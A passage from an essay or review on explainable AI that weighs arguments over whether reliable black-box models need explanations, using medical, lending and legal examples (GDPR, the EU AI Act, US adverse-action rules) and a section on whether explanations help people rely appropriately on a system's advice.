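Buijsman illustrates the last of these with a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but it would still fail the standard because experts know that the structure of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

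Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot supply the trust people want from them. If a second program explains the first, the user needs some reason to believe the second, and so on. Buijsman replied in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023) that explanation programs are often not black boxes themselves, and that some of what they report is correct, though limited, such as the smallest change to an input that would have altered the first program's output. Researchers can measure how faithful such reports are. An interpretable model, like the lender's points score, avoids the regress because there is no second program to trust.

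Durán and Jongsma's conclusion is more modest than the numbered argument. They say their account does not require transparency, but they later list transparency among the indicators of reliability and even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their first claim. They also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify acting. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, so its reliability can't determine what they should do.

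Krishnan asks what people want interpretability for and whether they could get it another way. According to Buijsman, she considers three aims: justifying belief in an output, preventing discrimination, and reconciling a person's judgement with the system's. For the first, she appeals to reliabilism. On discrimination, she points out that anyone with the outcomes can compare them across groups without looking inside the model. For reconciling judgements, she thinks it is enough to know which features the system considered. She also doubts that an account of a network's workings would justify anything. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary that shares her paper's title, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked to give reasons for an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

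Krishnan is right that comparing outcomes is often the most direct test for discrimination, but it works only for groups someone has thought to compare. A lender that records applicants' sex can check whether it refuses more women than men. It won't find out that it misjudges seasonal workers until somebody thinks to look at them separately. An explanation of a few odd refusals might give an analyst that idea.

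### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

London takes his examples mainly from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and when London wrote in 2019 it was still uncertain why it works. Doctors have also relied on false theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, and a series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concludes that where causal knowledge is lacking, doctors should judge an algorithm as they judge a drug, by testing how well it works. He writes that when people put explanation above testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed" (quoted in Theunissen and Browning,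 2022, *Putting explainable AI in context*).

In the 2023 paper, Buijsman objects that a treatment is different from a decision. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain that she prescribed it because the patient had certain symptoms and the drug had helped similar patients. A diagnostic network takes over a part of the doctor's reasoning for which people can normally get reasons. Buijsman admits that the objection does not settle the matter, since people may trust doctors more for their record than for their reasons.

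The objection is weaker than it looks, because a doctor could give the same sort of reason for following a network, that it did well on similar patients in a trial. The strength of that reason depends on how well anyone can judge which patients are similar. Doctors know enough about lithium and the body to worry about a patient with failing kidneys, but with a black box, nobody may suspect that a new camera matters until the errors appear. The analogy with drugs therefore supports the black box only as far as its testers know which differences to test for.

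London also asks for more than accuracy. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks it has been validated for, much as they approve a drug for particular uses, and he wants trials that compare the system with existing care and measure patient outcomes.

### Robbins on decisions and deciders

Robbins rejects a general requirement of explanation because he thinks the need for an explanation depends on the harm an action could do, whoever or whatever takes it. For example, he expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind when she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be silly to require that children be explainable, and he thinks requiring it of AI makes the same mistake.

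Many useful systems need no explanation if they are proven reliable. If a bank's model flags a card payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the purchase, and what matters is how often the model is right. If a model classifies a mole as malignant, the patient gets a biopsy. A strict rule requiring explanations would prevent the use of a program that detects voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest in emergency calls. Robbins reports that the program was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

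In the first two examples, something checks the output only when the model raises an alarm. If it calls a melanoma harmless, there may be no biopsy. Robbins says the emergency program cannot cause harm, because an operator whose program misses a cardiac arrest is no worse off than one without a program. But he concedes in a footnote, crediting the philosopher Seumas Miller, that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program detects one. The harm an unexplained output can do therefore depends partly on the habits of the people who receive it.

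Robbins is much less willing than the reliabilists to accept black boxes for high-stakes decisions. He thinks a loan refusal needs an explanation, so lenders should not leave it to machine learning, however accurate. He argues that making the model explainable would not help, because people can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

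The catch-22 fails because, as Buijsman points out, people can often evaluate a decision without being able to write down rules for making it. They can tell whether someone drives well but have a hard time describing in full how to drive. Similarly, a loan officer may know that heavy debt is a good reason to refuse a loan and that an applicant's height is a bad one, but have no idea how much weight each of 400 facts should get. The network can learn those weights, and the officer can still object if it refuses a loan because of the applicant's height.

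Robbins's point about actions still holds despite this. It applies the same demand to the lender's network and its human loan officers, because a refusal harms the applicant equally in either case.

### What a clean test record proves

How far testing can secure correct outputs depends on how rare the failures have to be. Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The probability that it gets through n test cases without failing is

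(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

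p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in n independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If the target is a failure rate below 4 in 100, 75 trials without a failure are enough. If the target is one in a million, the tester needs 3 million. A hospital that tried the system on 200 patients a day would take 15,000 days, or about 41 years, to complete that many trials. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. Developers can save time by using stored cases, but they then need 3 million cases for which someone knows the right answer.

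The trials also have to be independent, and real cases often aren't. If a lender approves 75 loans in a boom year and the borrowers repay them all, it has not shown that its default rate is below 4 in 100, because one recession could have made many of those borrowers default together. Strictly speaking, retraining also resets the count to zero, because a retrained model is a different function. Head office retrains its network whenever the data change, which helps keep the model accurate but prevents any single version from building up a long record.

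None of this weakens the reliabilists' case much where moderate error rates are acceptable. Doctors misread scans far more often than once in a million, and a few thousand well-chosen cases can show that a program misreads fewer. The case is harder to make for failures that must be extremely rare, such as a fatal dose from dose-AI. Engineers in other fields don't establish such low rates by testing alone. Bridge engineers, for example, use their knowledge of how steel behaves under load to draw conclusions about bridges they have not tested. Developers of a black box have much less knowledge of this kind to add to their test results.

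### When conditions change

The rule of three applies to cases like the ones in the test. Suppose that in actual use a fraction q of cases are of some new kind, on which the system fails with probability r. Its overall failure rate is then

(1 − q)p + qr.

A clean test record limits the failure rate on cases like those tested, but not on new kinds of cases. If one case in a thousand is new, and the system fails on one in ten of those, the new cases alone produce one failure in every 10,000 cases. That is a hundred times the target of one in a million, even though the testing was done correctly.

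Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. This method is reliable around ponds, but oil polarises light far more strongly than water, so the same method also leads dragonflies to land in pools of oil and get stuck. Because Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify belief in a model's outputs, they urge users to keep checking whether the model still fits the population it serves.

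Conditions in use can differ from those in testing from the first day. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Its developers trained it on sharp, well-lit and perfectly centred images, and it was about 90% accurate, roughly as good as a person. In practice, many photographs were off-centre, dark or slightly blurred. The system did far worse on these or could not read them, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. Explaining its individual outputs would hardly have helped. It needed a trial under working conditions, which London recommends, so the case counts more against relying on laboratory scores than against reliabilism.

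A well-known pneumonia case challenges the view that proven reliability makes explanation unnecessary. A neural network predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true of the patients in its data, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved lives. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it would have given asthmatic patients low priority and so removed the treatment that made the predictions true.

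London responds that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could answer. He advises developers to validate a system for one exact decision and use it for nothing else. This is good advice, but someone has to notice when the question the data can answer differs from the one the decision depends on. A test on past patients would have scored the prediction as correct. Doctors objected because they could see a link between asthma and low risk, and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They would not have known to object if the link had stayed hidden among thousands of parameters.

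In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that they generalise. Grote compares reliabilism, post hoc explanation and models that are interpretable by design, and finds the interpretable models most promising. The asthma case supports that preference when a doctor would recognise the hidden link, but gives it less support when a model relies on image patterns that have no medical name.

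### What people want besides correct outputs

The argument also assumes that people want explanations only to get correct outputs. Smart and colleagues reject this for decisions with serious moral consequences. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend and helps officials decide whom to release. Even if its scores are accurate on average across 10,000 prisoners, a prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of a score cannot present the model with extenuating circumstances or new information. In their view, a morally justified decision has to be open to challenge and somebody has to be answerable for it, and reliability doesn't provide either of these.

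They propose surrounding the model with human procedures, a "moral wrapper", and think demands to explain the model's inner workings may be misplaced. Their argument therefore shows that reliability isn't enough, but not that the missing element is explainability. An appeal panel could consider the prisoner's new information without knowing how the program calculated the score. But it would need to know at least which facts the score already included, or it might count the same fact twice. This still leaves open what reasons the prisoner has a right to.

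Before an industry deploys a dangerous system, its safety engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. McDermid and colleagues think explanations could be a key part of that evidence. Before deployment, explanations could help justify the choice of model and data to a regulator. Afterwards, explanations of critical outputs could show whether the assumptions in the original case still hold. McDermid and colleagues doubt that methods for checking learned models will ever be as rigorous as those for conventional software, and expect explanations to partly make up for this.

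They worked through the example of a decision-support system for patients on mechanical ventilators, comparing which inputs mattered most to two kinds of neural network. They concluded that performance alone was not enough to tell whether a model was suitable for giving safety-critical advice. They do not want explanations everywhere, and doubt that a running explanation would help the driver of a self-driving car. They would accept a more powerful model there as long as investigators could analyse it after an accident. They also warn that an interpretation that looks more rigorous than it is will produce unjustified trust.

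McDermid and colleagues can agree with the reliabilists that correct outputs are what matters here. The two sides disagree about whether testing alone can ensure correct outputs, and the arithmetic above supports McDermid and colleagues when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

In the 2026 paper, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but objects that an accurate system does not necessarily lead to accurate decisions. In one experiment he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could change their answers after seeing those of a system that was 86% accurate. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a control group without the system. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

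A reliabilist could reply that the humans should let the system decide. That would be reasonable for hotel reviews, but it would remove the person who can hear an objection. It is also unclear whether explanations would have helped the participants, since Buijsman acknowledges that the usual methods have made little or no difference in such experiments. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, its outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one. He advises avoiding setups in which a person merely approves or rejects the system's answer, and using AI in supporting roles instead, so that the person can explain the final decision without referring to the model's workings.

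Theunissen and Browning ask for a different kind of explanation, which they call institutional and which doesn't require knowing how the network works internally. The people who design and deploy a system should tell doctors what they built it to do, how and on whom they tested it, and how they will keep it accurate. For example, a doctor who uses a program to detect melanoma should know that its training images came mostly from light-skinned patients and that it is likely to be less reliable on darker skin.

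Reliabilists should welcome this demand because their argument depends on it. A doctor who has not run the tests cannot tell from an accuracy score whether they covered patients like hers. She needs someone to explain how the system was tested before she can rely on its record in place of an explanation of its output.

### Weather, mammograms and chest X-rays

Weather forecasting is one of the best cases for the reliabilists. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned model in regular service since February 2025, alongside its traditional physics-based model. At the launch it reported that the learned model did better on many measures, by up to 20%. Forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, and they can check new predictions every day, all over the world. If the model deteriorates, they will soon know, and they can compare it with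 the traditional model. Robbins also uses an accurate weather model as an example. He says an explanation might teach people something about the weather, but it would not be wrong to use the forecasts without one.

Even in weather forecasting, a model's accuracy on thousands of ordinary days is weak evidence that it will correctly forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, which is when people most need the forecast to be right. A physics-based model has an advantage in such a storm because the physical laws it uses still apply.

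Breast screening is a harder case, since a missed cancer may go unnoticed for months or years and the patient bears the consequences. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

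A higher detection rate could mean that the radiologists were finding harmless tumours. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those that screening missed, is more informative. In the results published in January 2026, it was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its purpose of establishing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

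This is strong evidence for using the system without a full account of how it works. The trial tested radiologists and software together, so it also answers Buijsman's worry that people may waste good advice. Like a drug trial, it has limits. It took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, so a clinic with different equipment would have to check whether the results apply there. Measuring rare failures also takes a lot of work. With more than 50,000 women in each group, there were only about 80 interval cancers in one and 90 in the other.

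The best-known case on the other side involves chest X-rays. Early in the covid pandemic, several teams trained models to recognise the disease from X-rays and reported excellent accuracy. Many had taken their images of covid patients from one set of hospitals and their images of other patients from another, so a model could score well by telling the hospitals apart. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee applied explanation methods to models of this kind and found that the models relied partly on shortcuts, such as text markers on the image and the patient's position, instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

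These models are old, and better testing would have caught much of the problem. The researchers needed no explanation of the models to see that accuracy fell sharply on X-rays from other hospitals. But they also found that testing at a new hospital could miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts worked there too. If two hospitals both position their sickest patients differently from the rest, a model that has learned to recognise the position will pass at both. It will start to fail when a hospital changes how it positions patients, and until then the only way to discover the fault is to find out which features of the image the model uses.

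## What people are owed when a system decides about them

Looking inside the chest X-ray models was useful because they were making mistakes. Suppose instead that the lender's network makes none, so everyone it rejects would have defaulted. Many of those people would still want to know why they were rejected, and some philosophers think the lender owes them an explanation. These philosophers' arguments do not depend on accuracy, so a better test record would not rebut them.

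### Planning and objecting

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to look after their own interests when dealing with institutions that have power over them.

People need to know how a system decides both before and after it makes a decision about them. Someone who hopes to buy a house in three years has to choose between paying off a credit card and building up savings, and can't choose sensibly without some idea of what lenders count. If she is later refused a loan, the lender may have used the wrong figure for her debts or misapplied its own rule, or she may think the rule itself is unfair. She can't raise any of these complaints if she is told only that she was refused.

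Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation gives the rules behind a decision and shows how they led to it. A normative explanation gives the institution's reasons for having those rules.

A perfectly accurate network would supply neither. Applicants would have fewer factual mistakes to complain about, but they would be no better able to plan. They could also still object to a rule that predicts well. If seasonal workers default more often, a network that predicts this is correct, but someone can still ask whether a careful seasonal worker should be penalized for what the others do.

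People who know a lender's rules can satisfy them without becoming better risks, for instance by moving a debt into a relative's name. This kind of gaming may be a good reason to keep a fraud detector's rules secret. It is a weaker reason for secrecy in ordinary lending, because much of what applicants would do in response to the rules, such as paying their bills on time, is what the lender wants.

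### Public reason

Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, starts from the institution's duties. The political philosopher John Rawls held that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so those who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons that everyone could accept as citizens. For example, a health ministry can defend the order of a waiting list by pointing to medical need, but not by citing scripture. Maclure extends this to organisations whose automated decisions affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities, and wants the law to require them to show that they can explain and justify those decisions.

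Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the argument that public reason requires explainable models. He argues that requiring officials to know how a model reaches its outputs would also rule out drugs like lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood. He agrees that officials need good reasons for allowing a model's use, but argues that regulators can give such reasons for a black box.

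Da Silva thinks these reasons would come from the checks on medical AI. In a country like Canada, a tool typically goes through clinical trials under an ethics board, and then regulators review its safety and efficacy if it counts as a medical device. Its cost and quality are often assessed before a province pays for it. The doctor who uses it has to follow professional guidelines and can be liable for using it on patients it hasn't been validated for. Da Silva admits that some tools escape some of these checks and that regulators often accept thin evidence. But the same is true of drugs, and he would strengthen the checks instead of banning black boxes.

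Da Silva also imagines a tool that has performed well for years on varied populations, and whose advice gives patients better results than following the average doctor did. Someone then analyses it with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and gets a bizarre explanation of which inputs mattered. Da Silva would treat this as a reason for more research and auditing, but would leave the tool on the market.

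This seems right for a diagnostic tool, but diagnosis is an easy case because the patient and the hospital both want the correct answer. The patient mostly needs evidence that the tool usually gives it. But a lender and an applicant want different things, and so do two patients who need the same kidney. A person who loses out in such a case wants to know why they did, and the fact that the ranking software passed its trials doesn't explain that.

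In discussing rationing, Da Silva relies on accountability for reasonableness, a widely used standard under which health authorities must make decisions publicly, on relevant grounds that those affected can be expected to accept, and with a chance to appeal. He thinks a black box can meet this standard. It can for the decision to adopt the software, but a patient appealing her own place in the queue needs reasons she can contest, which the case for adopting the software doesn't include. Da Silva also acknowledges that his defence is strongest for lower-risk tools.

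### Good reasons instead of inner causes

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that people can demand reasons but think most of the field has been looking for the wrong sort. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infection and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

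They argue that post hoc methods promise motivating reasons but fail to deliver them, and that a person affected by a decision should ask for normative reasons. The person has a right to a justification, which they define as a sufficiently acceptable ethical case for how the expected benefits and harms are distributed.

Their model is an appeal court, where a judge reviews whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound. She does not try to find out whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor privately favours the police.

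Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A list of weighted inputs would not tell him whether his place is fair. Someone has to compare his need, his chance of surviving surgery and the years he stands to gain with those of other patients, and make sure that considerations such as race played no part. They then imagine a queue of 100 in which 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, hold the first 50 places, and 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health, hold the rest. If Tom is 57th in that queue, it is hard to see what could justify his place, however the algorithm works. Perhaps a random draw could, but they doubt that a lottery is an acceptable way to allocate kidneys in normal times.

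They think decisions about scarce or vital goods should come with a justification, but that justifying each prediction in high-speed share trading would make no sense. For cases in between, people could apply for a justification. They think people, not machines, should write the justifications, because learning what most people approve of would not teach a machine what is right.

This correction is useful because an unfair decision remains unfair even when its causes are fully explained. But a justification depends more on the model's workings than the appeal court example suggests. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that a bribe to the trial judge would matter, so the actual cause of a decision can sometimes defeat a good stated reason. The same applies to Tom's case. If race must play no part in his ranking, somebody has to find out whether it did, and a sound argument for the ranking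 can't establish that. Babic and colleagues also imagine a fair and transparent kidney algorithm with one flaw, a penalty for patients who drive red sports cars. Their example shows, as they intend, that understanding a system may reduce trust in it. It also shows why people would want to understand the system, since few hospitals would think to check whether outcomes varied with the colour of patients' cars.

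### Whether the demand is a double standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position. A loan officer may be just as mistaken about why she refused someone, and nobody can check by examining her brain.

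Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it is a double standard to ask for a machine's inner workings. Officials justify their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted. A judge might say she gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and she wanted to rehabilitate him. Nobody asks what was happening in her brain, so an explanation at a similar level should be enough for a machine. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli classes people as black boxes, along with the most complex networks. He argues that an explanation in terms of something roughly like beliefs and goals will often be good enough to assess a decision, if it also tracks how the system behaves.

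Maclure answers that the comparison should be between institutions. Individual minds may be opaque, but courts and public bodies require their members to write down reasons, hear objections and submit to review, and these procedures partly make up for people's limited insight into their own minds. Da Silva replies that the same kinds of institution can be built around a black-box system.

Peters (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* that people often make their stated reasons true by acting on them later. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because his debts exceed 40% of his income. She may be wrong about why she refused him, but she has now committed herself to that reason. When the next applicant has the same debts and a more pleasant manner, she will feel some pressure to refuse him as well, and her colleagues can hold her to it. But if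 a separate program reports that a network refused someone because of his debts, the report has no effect on how the network treats the next applicant.

This difference is real, although its size depends on how consistent people are, and many people state a rule and then make exceptions for those they like. It also doesn't have to count against machines, because the lender can do the regulating itself. If it has told applicants that debts above 40% of income lead to refusal, it can check the network's decisions against that statement every month and override or retrain the network where they diverge. Few lenders may do this, but that would be the fault of the lenders rather than the network.

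In one respect it is fair to ask more of a machine than of a loan officer, because a machine can be tested more thoroughly. A tester can run the same application through a network a thousand times in seconds, changing one detail each time, while nobody could get an honest answer every time from a loan officer put through the same test. A single model's quirks also matter more because it applies them to everyone, whereas someone refused by an eccentric officer can try a different branch.

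### A refused loan and what would have changed it

A counterfactual explanation describes the changes to a person's case that would have produced a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using such explanations for automated decisions.

Suppose head office approves applicants if the network estimates their chance of repaying at 95% or more. One applicant earns $36,000 a year, owes $14,400 and has made two late payments in the past two years. The network's estimate is 91%, so the lender refuses. A program then submits altered copies of the application to the network. It raises the income in steps of $500, lowers the debts in steps of $100, removes a late payment, and tries combinations of these changes, noting where the estimate first reaches 95%.

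To compare changes in dollars with changes in late payments, the program divides each by s, the typical spread of that fact among applicants, and adds up the results:

size of change = |x′₁ − x₁| / s₁ + |x′₂ − x₂| / s₂ + …

Here x is the applicant's real value and x′ the altered one. Let the spreads be $12,000 for income, $6,000 for debts and 1 for late payments.

| Altered facts | Estimate | Decision | Size of change |
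|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | Refuse | 0 |
| One late payment | 93.6% | Refuse | 1.00 |
| Income $46,000 | 95.0% | Approve | 0.83 |
| Debts $9,600 | 95.0% | Approve | 0.80 |
| One late payment and debts $12,600 | 95.0% | Approve | 1.30 |

The smallest change that leads to approval is in debts, at 4,800 / 6,000 = 0.80. The lender can therefore tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had owed $9,600 instead of $14,400, with everything else the same.

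The program only needs to run the network, not read its parameters, so the method works even when the network belongs to another company that keeps it secret. The statement is also completely faithful to the network, because the program ran the network on that exact case.

The choice of statement is less objective than the statement itself. If the spread for income were set at $15,000, the income change would have a size of 0.67 and would rank first. The network takes in 400 facts, so the program may also have missed a smaller change. The lender can also choose which change to report. Suppose a neighbouring postcode would have raised the estimate to 95.4%. The sentence about debts would still be true, but the applicant would probably rather hear about the postcode, especially if the two areas differ mainly in their residents' ethnicity, because she could object to its use but not to the use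 of her debts. An auditor who can run the network could also test for the effect of postcode, again without examining the network's internal workings.

A counterfactual also describes the network, not the applicant's future. If she pays off $4,800 from her savings, her savings fall too, and they are among the 400 facts. Her new estimate might be 93%. Head office may also have retrained the network by the time she comes back. She could plan on the explanation only if the lender honored it, for example by promising to approve her within six months if she meets the stated condition. This would give the machine's explanation the binding effect that Peters finds in human ones.

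### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

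In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a woman in Austria had a genuine right to an explanation of an automated credit check (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because the check, run by the company Dun & Bradstreet, rated her a poor risk. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recounts that she asked the company for an explanation and it refused, citing trade secrets among other grounds. The Court held that the company had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually used to reach her result.

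The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, as the counterfactual does for the loan applicant. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that claims that information is a trade secret has to show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

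The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the law is that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, and so can't tell whether it treated them unfairly. The high-risk uses listed there include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires the makers to make human oversight possible. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

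Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require an explanation of how the model works internally.

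It applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right, so BEUC reads it as not applying whenever the GDPR's right does. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that this may limit its practical effect. It mainly adds cover for decisions in which a person takes a real part, since the GDPR provision concerns solely automated decisions. Even this addition is smaller than it looks, because the Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

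### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The European Parliament's June 2026 press release, *AI Act* (2026), reported a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package of changes that included delays. One cause of the delays was that technical standards on how companies can comply were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

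The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so the duties to make a credit-scoring system interpretable and open to oversight do not yet apply.

The amendment neither changes nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Going by the text, the article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Austria's social affairs ministry had told consumers to expect that date (Sozialministerium, 2025).

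It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The European Union also kept an exemption for high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the postponed date. The Act will cover their operators only if the systems' design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender could argue for either reason that Article 86 does not bind it yet. An applicant could answer that legislators would have listed the article if they had wanted to postpone it. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a refused borrower in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

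### Adverse-action notices in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender that refuses a complete application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

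According to the official commentary to the rule, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons listed must be the true ones. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short or how long would have been enough.

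American applicants thus get part of a causal explanation and no justification, which is almost the reverse of what Babic and colleagues recommend. Each approach would leave something out. A lender could write a decent ethical defence of its refusals without mentioning cars. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" gets no defence of the rule, but she knows what to complain about.

### Whether the model has to be explainable

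A right to reasons requires the system to be explainable in the sense that the lender can account for a refusal in terms the applicant understands, but the model need not be interpretable. A lender can follow the Court's suggestion about different personal data with only a record of the application, a saved copy of the network and the ability to run it. It can look for the principal reasons for an American notice in a similar way, by replacing each fact with the value typical of applicants who were only just approved and seeing which replacements raise the estimate most. This is less exact than reading a scorecard, because the effect of one fact can depend on others.

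A black-box model causes more trouble when people ask about the general rule than when they ask about their own case. Suppose an applicant learns that she would have been approved with debts of $9,600, while her neighbour, with the same income and late payments, would have been approved with debts of $17,000. If she asks why, the lender may be able to run further trials to find which combination of other facts explains the difference. But it may still be unable to state and defend a general rule that treats the two of them consistently. With a points score, the lender could show her the rule and she could dispute it.

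People who want to plan before they apply are in a similar position. A published scorecard tells them what to aim for. A lender that uses a neural network could let them try out imaginary applications online, but this would also help anyone trying to game the system or copy the model.

The case for an interpretable model is stronger when an institution has to defend a general policy to the people under it, as a public body allocating housing or kidneys does, than when it has to tell one person what counted against them. An institution that uses a black box for such a policy also has a duty to overrule the model when it finds a difference in treatment that it can't justify, however accurate the model has been.

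## Whether explanations help people judge a system's advice

A lender or hospital can overrule a model only if someone notices that it is wrong. That person is usually the one who receives its output, such as a loan officer or radiologist. A common argument for explainability is that explanations help this person decide when to follow the system. Experiments can test this claim because it is a prediction about behaviour, unlike the claim that institutions owe people reasons.

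### Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

People rely on a system appropriately if they accept its advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish appropriate reliance from trust, which researchers have often measured instead. Someone who trusts an accurate system and accepts all its advice will usually be right, but without distinguishing good advice from bad.

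An average accuracy score can hide this failure. Suppose the lender tests two groups of loan officers on 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. The network's advice is correct on 80 and wrong on 20. One group sees only the advice, and the other also sees an explanation.

| Officers | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
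| Advice only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Advice and explanation | 76 | 2 | 78 |

The officers with explanations make more right decisions, but they have almost stopped catching the network's mistakes, and they would have got 80 right by accepting all its advice. The explanations would still look like a success in an experiment that reported only the last column.

In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer. The share of right decisions is therefore

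a × c + (1 − a) × r,

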